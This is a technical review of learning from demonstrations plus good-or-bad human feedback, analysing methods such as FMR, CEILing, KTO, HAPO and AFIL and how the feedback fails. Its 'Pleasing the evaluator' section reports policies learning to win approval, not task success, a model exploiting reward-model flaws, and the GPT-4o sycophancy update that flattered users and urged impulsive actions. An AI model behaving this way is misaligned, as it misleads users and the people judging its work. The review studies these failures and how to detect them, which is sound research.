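Evaluative feedback alone improved on the initial 10 demonstrations by 11 percentage points, far less than corrections did. When a policy rarely does the right thing, the teacher has few good actions to approve. Chisari and colleagues also blame imprecise timing, which let some bad actions into the training data.

Comparing CEILing with IWR gives the best estimate of what evaluative labels add to corrections, since IWR keeps the bad steps that CEILing discards. CEILing's average gain over IWR was 7 points, ranging from 3 on the microwave and button tasks to 12 on the charger task. With three runs per task, the smaller gains could be due to chance. IWR beat HG-DAgger by about 13 points, which suggests that keeping the robot's uncorrected steps helps even when some of them are bad.

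CEILing also beat cloning 100 perfect demonstrations, using a similar number of episodes, only 10 of which were full demonstrations. This supports collecting data where the policy goes wrong. It is weaker evidence for evaluative feedback, because IWR, which used no evaluative labels, also beat cloning the 100 demonstrations. On four other tasks with a physical arm, CEILing succeeded in 83% to 95% of test episodes after 42 to 61 minutes of training per task.

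### Human feedback in adversarial imitation

CEILing never learns directly from a bad action, but *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback* (Huang, Juan and colleagues, 2021) combines demonstrations with feedback that can penalise one. It builds on adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and the agent earns a reward for being hard to distinguish. An agent trained by adversarial imitation alone seldom does better than its demonstrator.

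Their method, GAIRL, adds a network that predicts human feedback, much as TAMER does. The trainer gives +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, with larger values for reaching the goal or failing. Every demonstrated action also counts as +1. The agent's reward is

imitation reward + weight × predicted human feedback.

Reinforcement learning then maximises the total reward over time. A prediction network can extend a label to similar actions, and the reinforcement learner can discourage an action that leads to a bad one later, but FMR's penalty does not explicitly do either.

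Huang and colleagues tested the combination on six simulated control tasks against agents that used only the imitation reward or only the predicted feedback. The combination did best overall, and it came close to optimal performance even with imperfect demonstrations. The agents without human feedback generally did no better than their demonstrators.

Feedback alone worked well on simple tasks. It eventually produced an optimal policy for balancing a pole on a cart, but it did far worse than the demonstrations on a simulated hopper and a running robot. Performance on these two robots peaked at a feedback weight of 0.5 and then fell, whereas performance on the simpler tasks kept improving up to a weight of 1. Demonstrations therefore seem most useful when a task is too complex to teach through approval and disapproval alone.

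The study has several weaknesses as evidence about ordinary human feedback. The lead researchers acted as the trainers, each result comes from three random seeds, and each task used the feedback weight that gave the best final performance. The larger values for success and failure also resemble a conventional task reward, so the gain may not come mainly from judging individual actions. Training took one or two million steps, which is easy to run in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

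### Direct comparisons

Recent studies have compared offline and interactive training more directly, though mostly with expert actions instead of evaluative labels. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) used 4,000 simulated episodes for each kind of training. In the interactive version, the policy acted for 10 episodes at a time, and an expert then supplied the right decisions. Interactive training lowered the average cost of the solutions for every type of expert tested. Extra queries helped less as the data covered more of the relevant states, and training time more than doubled for one expert.

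Interaction may help most when the learner is too simple to copy the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, 2026) trained networks of different sizes to imitate an expert network with 64 units in each layer. When the learner was as large as the expert, both cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank to as few as two units per layer, even though DAgger received expert actions for the states it reached.

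The paper's own method, OVI, held up much better. It also asks the expert for actions in the states the learner reaches, but uses those actions to estimate the value of each possible action instead of copying the expert's exact choices. A small network may be able to learn which actions are good enough even if it cannot reproduce how the expert chooses among them. An offline method that also estimated values generally deteriorated faster than OVI, so the advantage seems to depend on combining value estimates with interaction.

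*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for language models. The study created experts by giving a model further training, then trained the original model to imitate them. Cloning an expert's answers matched its performance, and scoring the learner's own answers instead improved neither accuracy nor speed. Cloning fell well short when the learner could not match the data, such as answers from a much stronger model. That experiment did not include interactive training with the stronger model, so we don't know how much of the gap interaction would have closed.

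*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that continuing to collect preference comparisons as the policy acts outperformed two purely offline methods in two test environments. Starting with offline preferences also made the later learning more efficient.

The most important comparison for FMR is between giving good-or-bad labels to recorded actions and giving the same number of labels to the policy's own actions, with the same base method and penalty. None of these experiments isolates that comparison. The existing results suggest that labelling the policy's own actions would help more where the recordings leave gaps, but they don't show by how much.

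### Supervision time and safety

Feedback during training requires a person to watch even when nothing goes wrong. Volunteers using CEILing corrected only 14% to 27% of the simulated robot's steps, but they had to watch the whole time. With recorded actions, people can give feedback when they have time.

The type of feedback also affects how many labels are needed. *CueLearner* (2025) studied relative feedback, in which a person indicates how to improve an action, and found that it needed significantly fewer labels than numerical scores. It also worked for adapting a policy after deployment. Relative feedback is especially useful in an unfamiliar state, where the learner may not have a good alternative action.

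Letting a flawed policy act can also be dangerous. CEILing reduces the risk by starting from demonstrations and allowing the teacher to stop the arm. Stopping is a weaker safeguard for a fast vehicle, because a supervisor may react too late. Recording a skilled driver's deliberate errors is safer, but those errors may differ from the policy's.

A compromise is to record the policy's actions first and ask for feedback later. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Atari games and simulated motorway driving. The agent acts for a while, then a person reviews short segments and may suggest a better action in each. The agent trains further, and the cycle repeats. The previous version of the agent supplies provisional labels for states that nobody reviewed, which reduces the human work. The reviewer does not have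 to react in real time, but the agent acts without supervision, so the approach suits simulators and settings where mistakes do little harm.

FMR could use the same cycle. An evaluator could replay the trained policy's own episodes in the interface that Poole and Lee built for demonstrations, label them, and add the labels to the next round of training. The cloning loss should exclude steps labelled bad, because imitating them works against FMR's penalty on them. FMR could do this by giving those steps a cloning weight of zero, as CEILing does, while keeping the penalty.

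## How does corrective feedback fail, and how can the failure be detected?

Corrective feedback can fail because the penalty is too strong or too weak, or because the labels are wrong. The labels may also describe the situation instead of the action, the action space may be too large for the labels to cover, or the policy may learn to please the person giving the feedback. Log-likelihood penalties can also grow without bound, gradients can fade, and imperfect data can have little overlap. Most of these problems leave at least one common measure looking normal.

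### The wrong strength

Poole and Lee varied α and β separately on PathBB, using ReCOIL with 10 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations. The penalty depends on the two settings only through α log β, so both sweeps fit on one scale:

| α log β | α | β | Success | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | – | – | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| 0.23 | 0.1 | 10 | 50.6% | 20.9% |
| 0.41 | 1 | 1.5 | 59.2% | 13.4% |
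| 2.30 | 1 | 10 | 70.8% | 9.7% |
| 4.61 | 1 | 100 | 70.2% | 19.1% |
| 6.91 | 1 | 1,000 | 70.9% | 9.8% |
| 23.0 | 10 | 10 | 67.2% | 9.2% |
| 230 | 100 | 10 | 51.0% | 7.4% |

The strongest penalty gives the lowest misalignment, but the agent misses the goal in about half of its episodes. Tuning α by misalignment alone would therefore select a policy that reaches the goal less often than ReCOIL does without labels. At that strength, the penalty probably outweighs the imitation loss. Few of the labelled runs follow the bottom wall, so the labels show little about how to finish the route, and the agent has to learn that from the expert demonstrations.

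In the β sweep, misalignment doubles at β = 100 and returns to its earlier level at β = 1,000. A steadily growing penalty is unlikely to cause this, so the jump probably reflects chance differences between the five training runs. A single run with 57% misalignment would explain it if the other four matched the average at β = 10. Chance can therefore move misalignment by almost ten points on this task, so the sweep is too noisy to distinguish α = 1 from α = 10. The 20-point loss of success at α = 100 is harder to explain by chance.

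It helps to test feedback strengths at least a factor of ten apart and look at both goal completion and violations for every training run. It is also useful to count the episodes that reach the goal without any violation. That number can't be calculated from the two averages, because the violations may all occur in failed episodes or all in successful ones.

### Wrong labels

Poole and Lee did not test what happens when labels are wrong, but the form of the penalty allows a rough estimate of the effect. When the same action appears many times in the recordings, FMR responds to the average of that action's labels. If an evaluator reverses a random 20% of the labels, the average shrinks by 40%, which has the same effect as lowering α from 1 to 0.6.

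A wrong label can do more damage when there are few labels. At the junction with five bad turns and one good one, five correct labels lower the probability of the bad turn to 0.38. If one of the five is +1 by mistake, it cancels one of the other four, and the probability is 0.55, the same as with only three correct labels. An agent that takes its most probable action then goes back to making the bad turn.

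Random errors matter less when the learner keeps receiving new judgements. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models to write code, using unit tests to judge the code, and reversed some of the test results. They chose which results to reverse anew each time a problem came up. With up to 20% of the results reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training on correct results, although the confidence intervals allow for a larger loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, a 2025 paper on graded ratings of whole episodes, found that random noise slowed learning.

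With a fixed set of labels, errors don't average out over time in this way. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) reversed good-or-bad labels on single actions, which makes its test the closest to FMR's situation. A scripted teacher labelled the actions of an agent balancing a pole on a cart. With unlimited labels, the agent still learned slowly when 40% of them were wrong. With a limited number, its performance deteriorated and it lost skills it had already learned. FMR might degrade more gently, because the agent in that test used a log-likelihood update, which has no lower bound for negative labels. But FMR also reuses the same wrong labels throughout a million training batches.

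Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied fixed errors in language-model training. Earlier work had reported that models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, training on wrong answers gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on clean data. With half the answers wrong, algorithms designed to tolerate noise did no better than the standard algorithm.

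The same study also tested real human errors, using a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. The researchers checked 600 examples and had to correct 62% of them. Training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. Human errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of question, whereas the noise-correcting algorithms mostly assume that errors are independent and occur at a known rate.

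#### Generous evaluators

Human evaluators commonly approve too much. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people watch recordings of a robot arm and press one key for good and another for bad, much as FMR's evaluator did. Although half the recordings showed clear failures, people gave an average of 1.7 positive labels for every negative one, and 2.7 when the robot had a cute face. The effect of the face could be due to chance (p = 0.061). A failed run can also contain many acceptable steps, so the ratio alone does not prove the labels were wrong. However, Eggers and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 17% of trainers kept praising a Tetris program that played very badly.

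How much a judge's generosity matters depends on the training method. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, and found that the outcome depends on the share of good answers the judge approves minus the share of bad answers it approves. If the difference is positive, the judge's errors mainly slow learning, but if it is negative, training makes the model worse. Experiments with Python problems showed the same switch at zero.

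This result is too optimistic for FMR. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so general leniency cancels out, while FMR measures every label against zero. Suppose an evaluator labels every action, approving 95% of the good ones and 55% of the bad ones. The approval rates differ by 0.40, so GRPO would still learn. But the average label on a bad action is 0.55 − 0.45, or +0.10, so FMR slightly encourages bad actions, even where the alternative is an unlabelled expert action.

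Discarding the positive labels on the imperfect data would change that average from +0.10 to −0.45. In Poole and Lee's navigation tests, FMR worked about as well without those labels in most cases, so discarding them is a reasonable precaution.

#### Late evaluators

Late interventions also produce wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues studied delayed interventions by having people supervise a simulated car on a busy motorway. One method they tested, EIL, learns a cost from the steps just before each intervention and treats steps outside that window as good. When people intervened late, some of the "good" steps already contained the error. The resulting policy drove faster than any other in the comparison, and every test run ended early, usually because the car crashed or left the road. Simply cloning the interventions gave a failure rate of 85%.

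Marking all 30 steps before an intervention as bad also worked poorly. The method Zhu and colleagues propose, which uses the supervisor's own rating of each delay, failed in 34% of runs, and in 58% when rough preset values replaced those ratings. Like the 30-step rule, FMR's 600 ms window makes an all-or-nothing assumption, but over a much shorter period.

Variation between people is not always harmful. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a 2026 study with eight participants, people often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar returns, but training on their ratings still worked nearly as well as training on simulated ones. The participants rated whole trajectories, where a momentary slip matters less than it does for a label on a single step.

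#### Auditing the labels

The most direct check is to have a second person label a sample of the recordings without seeing the first person's labels. Their labels should be compared separately for each part of the task, because high average agreement can hide errors concentrated in one part. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined unit tests that sometimes approve faulty code. Overall performance stayed within the preset margin, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. In PathBB, an evaluator could label reliably along the right-hand wall but carelessly along the bottom wall, where there are few recordings.

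Software can suggest which labels to review. The method of Li and colleagues trains a classifier on a few dozen trusted labels, then reverses the labels that disagree most strongly with the classifier's predictions. In the pole-balancing task, the agent learned well with this method even when 30% of the labels were wrong. However, the method requires a known error rate, and Li and colleagues tested only errors that were equally likely in both directions, unlike those of a generous evaluator. For preference data, *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) reports that removing suspected errors from widely used data sets improved the results of several training methods.

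### Judging the situation instead of the action

Labels can accurately describe how well a task is going and still be useless for choosing an action. Beck and colleagues had this problem with their score-predicting network, whose predictions depended little on the steering angle.

The data collection method made this likely. In a third of the recordings, the driver straightened out at the edge of the road and stayed there for a while, so only the brief return to the middle earned good scores. The dataset includes about two frames per second, so a two-second return would contribute only about four examples. Predicting "bad" for every steering angle at the edge would therefore have been right most of the time, but would not help the car choose one.

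FMR does not predict labels, but its evaluator can make the same mistake by holding down the "bad" key whenever the agent is in a hazard. Suppose the recordings of a hazardous state contain five steps that steer out and one that steers further in. Cloning alone gives steering out a probability of 0.83. Labeling only the bad step −1 raises this to 0.88, but labeling all six steps −1 lowers it to 0.45, because most of the penalized steps steer out.

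The automatic speed-limit labels have this weakness too. A robot braking from well above the limit gets a negative label at every step until it drops below the limit, even though braking is correct. This probably did little harm in Poole and Lee's experiments, since most of the fast robots were trained to go fast and had no reason to brake. It would matter more in recordings of people who speed up by accident and then correct themselves.

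An engineer can check whether the feedback labels depend on the action by training two small classifiers, one that predicts the labels from the state alone and one that predicts them from the state and action. If the second is hardly more accurate, the labels contain little information about which action to prefer. To test a learned feedback model, the engineer can hold the state fixed, vary the action and see whether the predicted score changes.

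The remedy is to show different actions in the same state. Zhu and colleagues do this artificially by adding random noise to the supervisor's actions, which gives each of these states both better and worse actions, and training their cost model to predict the size of the noise. When they left this step out, 99% of the motorway runs failed.

### Too many actions

The walking robot in SlowWalk has six joints with three settings each, which gives 729 possible actions. A negative label applies to only one of these actions, but twelve others differ from it in a single joint, and some of them may produce almost the same fast stride. The robot's states also vary continuously, so a labelled state will rarely have a second recorded action to receive the probability removed from the negatively labelled one.

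Suppose the policy gives probability 0.5 to a labelled fast step, 0.1 to the slow step an expert would take, and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other 727 actions. If training adjusts each action's score separately, the first small update from the penalty moves about a quarter of the probability lost by the fast step to the slow step and the rest to the other 727 actions, many of which could make the robot fall.

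For this task, Poole and Lee gave every expert action a positive label, which strengthens a specific alternative, and doubled α to 2. They say the two changes improved performance but don't report separate results for each, so it is unclear which mattered more. Doubling α is equivalent to raising β to 100, the setting with the unexpectedly high misalignment on PathBB. It worked well here, which is another sign that the jump on PathBB was due to chance.

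The adjustments did not help every method. FMR raised DemoDICE's return from 0.62 to 0.81 with 25 expert demonstrations but lowered it with only 10. The large action space, which Poole and Lee blame, cannot fully explain this, because FMR halved ReCOIL's misalignment with the same 729 actions and the same data. ReCOIL alone earned a return of 0.75, compared with 0.39 for DemoDICE, so it had more competent behaviour to fall back on when penalized.

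The symptom of failure is a fall in the probability of the labelled actions without a matching fall in misalignment. Tracking where the probability went would distinguish the possible causes. If it moved to neighbouring combinations, the labels are too narrow. If it spread over actions that nobody recorded, the policy needs more good examples or positive labels.

### Pleasing the evaluator

If training keeps reinforcing whatever new behaviour people approve of, the policy can learn to win approval without doing the task better. Even a small bias in the feedback can grow over repeated rounds. Suppose users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 70% of candid ones, and each round of training multiplies the probability of each type by its approval rate, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If 10% of the answers are flattering at the start, 11% are after one round and 62% after twenty.

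Something similar happened to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, when an update released on 25 April 2025 made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

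OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a bias in the ratings. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. It has since said it will add such tests and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

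Fixed offline labels limit this process. FMR's evaluator judges recordings made before training, so the policy cannot try a new behaviour, get approval for it and learn to repeat it. The cloning loss also keeps the policy close to the behaviour people recorded.

The evaluator's bias remains in the labels, though. If an evaluator likes smooth movements and doesn't notice that a smooth path clips a hazard, FMR will encourage that path. Two extensions would bring back the risk of exploitation. One is to train a model of the evaluator and optimise the policy against its predictions, which means the policy can learn actions that the model wrongly scores highly. The other is to label the policy's own episodes after each round of training, which helps with unfamiliar situations but recreates the loop in the example.

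The best check is a measure that does not depend on the evaluator. The simulator's record of hazard violations serves this purpose on the navigation tasks, but not on the speed-limit tasks, because there the simulator also supplies the labels. The clearest warning is that the evaluator's approval rises while the independent measure stays flat or gets worse.

| Failure | Cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
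| Wrong strength | α log β too low or too high | Few violations but low success, or little change at all | Vary the strength widely and count successes without violations |
| Wrong labels | Random errors, generosity or late reactions | Mistakes persist where labels should have corrected them | Have a second person label a sample, and compare by part of the task |
| Judging the situation | Nearly all actions in bad states have bad labels | The policy avoids recovery actions, or predicted scores ignore the action | Test whether the state alone predicts the labels |
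| Too many actions | Each label covers one action among hundreds | Labelled actions become rarer but misalignment does not fall | Track which actions gain probability |
| Pleasing the evaluator | Repeated training on new approval | Approval rises but performance does not | Use a measure that the evaluator's judgement does not affect |

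## Does the method carry over to large robot models and language models?

Poole and Lee tested FMR only on small networks that choose from a fixed list of actions, so there is no direct evidence that its penalty would help a large robot model or a language model. The general approach of combining imitation with labelled failures has carried over to both, using different losses from FMR's.

### KTO: a loss for single good-or-bad labels

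Developers usually train a chat model by cloning good answers and then adjust it using human judgements. A common way to make that adjustment, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the reference policy, π_ref, is normally the model as it was after cloning. DPO's loss for a pair is

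−log σ(scale × (r_good − r_bad)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Users more often rate a single answer than compare two. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for these unpaired labels. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. With z as that point, the cost of each labelled answer, in the form given in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), is:

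- for a good answer, good weight × [1 − σ(scale × (r − z))];
- for a bad answer, bad weight × [1 − σ(scale × (z − r))].

The reference point is an estimate of the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. A good answer therefore counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen, relative to the reference policy, by more than this estimate.

Like FMR's penalty, the loss on a bad answer cannot fall below zero. With a scale of 1 and z at zero, it simplifies to the weight on bad answers times π/(π + π_ref), while FMR's default penalty is 2.30π. Both approach zero as the policy stops producing the mistake.

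KTO's loss reinforces a good answer less strongly as the answer becomes unlikely, whereas FMR's cloning loss does not weaken. If the answer's probability fell to a hundredth of its reference value, the gradient with respect to its log-probability would have a magnitude of about 0.01 under KTO, compared with 1 under cloning.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split DPO's pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. A version of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, given rewards of only +1 and −1, also did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, though it was sensitive to its settings.

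### Learning from the moments before a person takes over

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to vision-language-action (VLA) models. Their method, HAPO, first trains OpenVLA, a pretrained VLA model, to imitate expert demonstrations. A person then watches the robot work and takes over when it gets into difficulty. HAPO labels the ten steps before each takeover as bad and all other steps as good. Their physical arm acted 20 times a second, so ten steps lasted half a second, close to FMR's 600 ms window.

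Unpaired labels suit robots because physical actions are hard to undo. Once an arm has knocked over a block, nobody can restore exactly the same state to record a better action.

OpenVLA poses a further problem because it represents each movement as a series of tokens, much like words. If the correct movement is at position 100 on a numbered scale, position 101 is almost right and position 200 is badly wrong, but a token-based loss treats both just as wrong tokens. A token's probability is therefore a poor guide to the size of the physical error.

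HAPO corrects for this through KTO's two weights. It converts the policy's predicted tokens back into a movement and measures the distance to the recorded one. Dividing by the total distance in the training batch gives a relative error, w. The weights are then

- for a good action, 1 − exp(−good setting × w);
- for a bad action, exp(−bad setting × w).

If both settings are 5, a good action with a relative error of 0.30 gets a weight of 0.78, while one with an error of 0.02 gets 0.10. Bad actions with the same errors get weights of 0.22 and 0.90. Training therefore concentrates on good actions that the policy gets badly wrong and on bad actions that it is close to repeating.

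The correction is partial because the loss still lowers the probability of only the recorded tokens, even though the weight depends on physical distance. Some of that probability could move to neighbouring tokens that produce almost the same failure.

Xia and colleagues tested HAPO on four simulated tasks, with 300 expert demonstrations and 50 supervised runs per task:

| Method | Coffee | Stacking | Assembly | Square | Average |
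|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cloned model | 44% | 46% | 44% | 28% | 40.5% |
| Cloning the supervised runs too | 42% | 50% | 36% | 28% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 52% | 46% | 28% | 22% | 37.0% |
| KTO | 48% | 52% | 46% | 32% | 44.5% |
| HAPO | 60% | 54% | 46% | 32% | 48.0% |

The paper reports KTO's average as 43.5%, but the four results average 44.5%. The distance-based weights account for the difference between KTO and HAPO, nearly all of which comes from the coffee task. Every result is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per task. With that many trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the ranking of the closest methods is uncertain.

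DPO was at a disadvantage because it needed pairs of good and bad actions. Xia and colleagues had to create the bad actions by adding random noise to the model's predictions, so DPO never learned from the robot's real mistakes.

On a physical arm that had to fit a square piece over a stick, HAPO raised success from 65% to 85%. With the stick in new positions, HAPO raised success from 25% to 55%, while cloning the supervised runs lowered it to 10%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

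The experiments do not show how much of the gain came from penalising failures, because KTO and HAPO also compare the policy with a reference and the cloning methods do not. Training with the same loss but no examples labelled bad would separate the two effects.

### Learning failures separately

Many newer robot models generate a short sequence of movements by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. These models do not readily give the probability of a particular action, so a penalty has no simple quantity to lower. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the training loss unchanged and using failures when the robot chooses its movements.

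Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL) has two action generators that share one vision-language network. One learns to imitate successful runs and the other failed ones. The failures come from running a pretrained model, and no one has to label individual actions.

At each noise-removal step, both generators make a prediction, and AFIL combines them:

guided prediction = success prediction − weight × failure prediction.

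The weight depends on the angle between the two predictions:

weight = scale × (1 − cosine of the angle).

When the predictions point the same way, the weight is zero. This avoids harm because successful and failed runs often begin with the same reach towards an object, and the robot shouldn't be steered away from that movement. If the success prediction is (1, 0) and the failure prediction is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6. With a scale of 1, the weight is then 0.4 and the result is (0.76, −0.32), which turns away from the failure prediction.

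Too much guidance makes the robot perform worse. On a stacking task, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 5 lowered success from 84.7% to 76.0%. But an engineer can change this scale, unlike FMR's penalty weight, without retraining the model.

Zheng and colleagues built AFIL on π0.5, a strong pretrained VLA model, and ran 150 trials on each of five simulated tasks:

| Training and guidance | Average on three short tasks | Average on two long tasks |
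|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 67.3% | 39.0% |
| Successful and corrected runs | 82.9% | 50.7% |
| With failure guidance at a fixed weight | 87.1% | 54.3% |
| With adaptive failure guidance | 91.1% | 64.0% |

The corrected runs begin as failures and continue with a repair by a motion planner. They are extra examples of good behaviour, and across the five tasks they produced more than half of the total improvement. For guidance without them, the clearest result comes from a task with a bowl, a plate and a spoon, where success rose from 38.6% to 50.7%. (The same test included a peg-lifting task, but its figures conflict with the main results.)

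The physical test isolates the effect of the guidance better, because Zheng and colleagues used the same trained model with and without it. With the guidance, success at picking up a yellow cube rose from 50% to 92% over 50 trials, a large effect but on one simple task. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks where π0.5 already averaged 96.9%, AFIL reached 98.4%.

*WorldGuide* is closer to FMR in form, because it adds a failure-based penalty to an imitation loss. In this method, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, first train a network to predict the visual consequences of actions, using both successful and failed runs. They then match successes with failures that look almost identical, and train the network to tell their outcomes apart. Finally, they freeze it and train the robot policy on

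imitation loss + 0.1 × distance between the predicted outcome and a successful one.

The distance changes smoothly with the action, so its gradient shows which way to adjust the action, which a good-or-bad label does not. The prediction network is needed only during training. WorldGuide averaged 98.4% on LIBERO, against 97.2% for an earlier method whose prediction network learned only from expert data. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the failure data.

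### Tagging failures is not enough

A simpler approach is to tell the model how each recorded run ended. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on robot tasks with hidden traps, such as a transparent lid over a box. They fine-tuned two robot models on successful and failed runs, adding "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each instruction. At test time, they always used "Outcome: success".

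The table shows how many task instances each model solved within three attempts:

| Model and training steps | New instances, successes only | New instances, with failures | Training instances, successes only | Training instances, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 steps | 5 of 31 | 3 of 31 | 14 of 62 | 5 of 62 |
| π0.5, 50,000 steps | 7 of 31 | 2 of 31 | 13 of 62 | 10 of 62 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 of 31 | 1 of 31 | 14 of 62 | 6 of 62 |

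Adding failures made both models worse, and π0.5 did worse at both training lengths. Xie and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, so adding failures left less training on successful runs. This may explain the decline, but they did not isolate the cause. Training longer on the mixture, so that each model gets as much training on successful runs as it did without failures, would test this explanation.

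Outcome tags also differ from a penalty because the loss still trains the model to imitate every failed action, and relies on the tag to keep that behaviour separate. AFIL imitates failures too, but it subtracts the failure prediction when it chooses an action, which the LEAF models did not do.

Language models show a similar weakness. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a method that marks good and bad answers with different control tokens and asks for a good answer at test time. It never outperformed DPO, and methods like DPO had a significant advantage on models with at least 13 billion parameters.

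General-purpose AI agents made better use of failure on the LEAF tasks without extra training. On tasks that reset after a failed attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time when it kept the history of its earlier attempts, and 62% when it retried without that history. A model that can reason about a failure may therefore need only a record of it to learn from it, at least within a single session.

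### Search agents and chat models

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, used KTO to train agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They first trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to imitate successful searches, then used KTO to train them on whole searches labelled good or bad. A good search was complete, used its tools correctly and reached an answer that the evidence supported. Searches were labelled bad for faults such as a wrong answer, a timeout, an unsupported conclusion or needless searching after the agent had enough evidence.

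They also trained a DPO version from the same pool of searches. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the accuracies were:

| Model | After cloning | After cloning and DPO | After cloning and KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| 27 billion parameters | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

KTO improved on cloning and DPO did not, but the evidence is weak. With KTO, the larger model gave three more correct answers than with cloning, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that this gain is statistically significant. The two methods also differed in their data as well as their loss, since KTO used separate labelled searches and DPO used selected pairs. DPO's lower score may therefore reflect how the researchers paired the searches.

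KTO also increased timeouts, even though they were labeled as bad in its training data. They rose from 9.5% to 20.0% for the smaller model and from 15.5% to 26.0% for the larger one. Chen and colleagues link this to a stronger tendency to check answers. Checking probably appeared in many of the good searches, so training on the labels reinforced it even when it used up the available time.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO, which combines accepted and rejected examples with a stay-close term, on the language model Gemma 2B. The model generated four answers to each of 500,000 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences ranked them, and PMPO accepted the top two and rejected the bottom two. The model learned faster with both kinds of label than with either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO.

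In an independent comparison judged by GPT-4, the trained model beat the original, but its lead shrank partway through training because it had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model. The version with both kinds of label reached that point soonest, so learning faster from the evaluator also made it pick up the evaluator's errors sooner.

### When good answers lose probability

Lowering the probability of a bad answer can also lower the probability of a good one, because answers share words, grammar and steps of reasoning, and the same network parameters produce both. DPO does not necessarily prevent this, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities.

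Suppose a model gives a good answer a log-probability of −10 and a bad one −12. Training lowers these to −15 and −25. The gap has grown from 2 to 10, but the good answer has become about 150 times less likely. The table shows what happens to the loss if the original model is the reference, the scale is 0.1, and KTO has equal weights of 1 and a reference point of zero:

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
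| DPO | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| KTO, both answers | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| DPO plus 0.1 × cloning loss on the good answer | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| KTO plus 0.1 × cloning loss on the good answer | 2.00 | 2.34 |

The change lowers both the DPO and KTO losses, even though KTO has a separate term for the good answer. With a small cloning loss added, the change raises the total loss instead, because making the good answer less likely now adds more to the loss than suppressing the bad one removes.

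*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) adds a cloning term of this kind, also weighted 0.1, to a loss that widens the log-probability gap between the answers. The gap term stops once the difference reaches 1.5, so it no longer affects pairs that the model already distinguishes.

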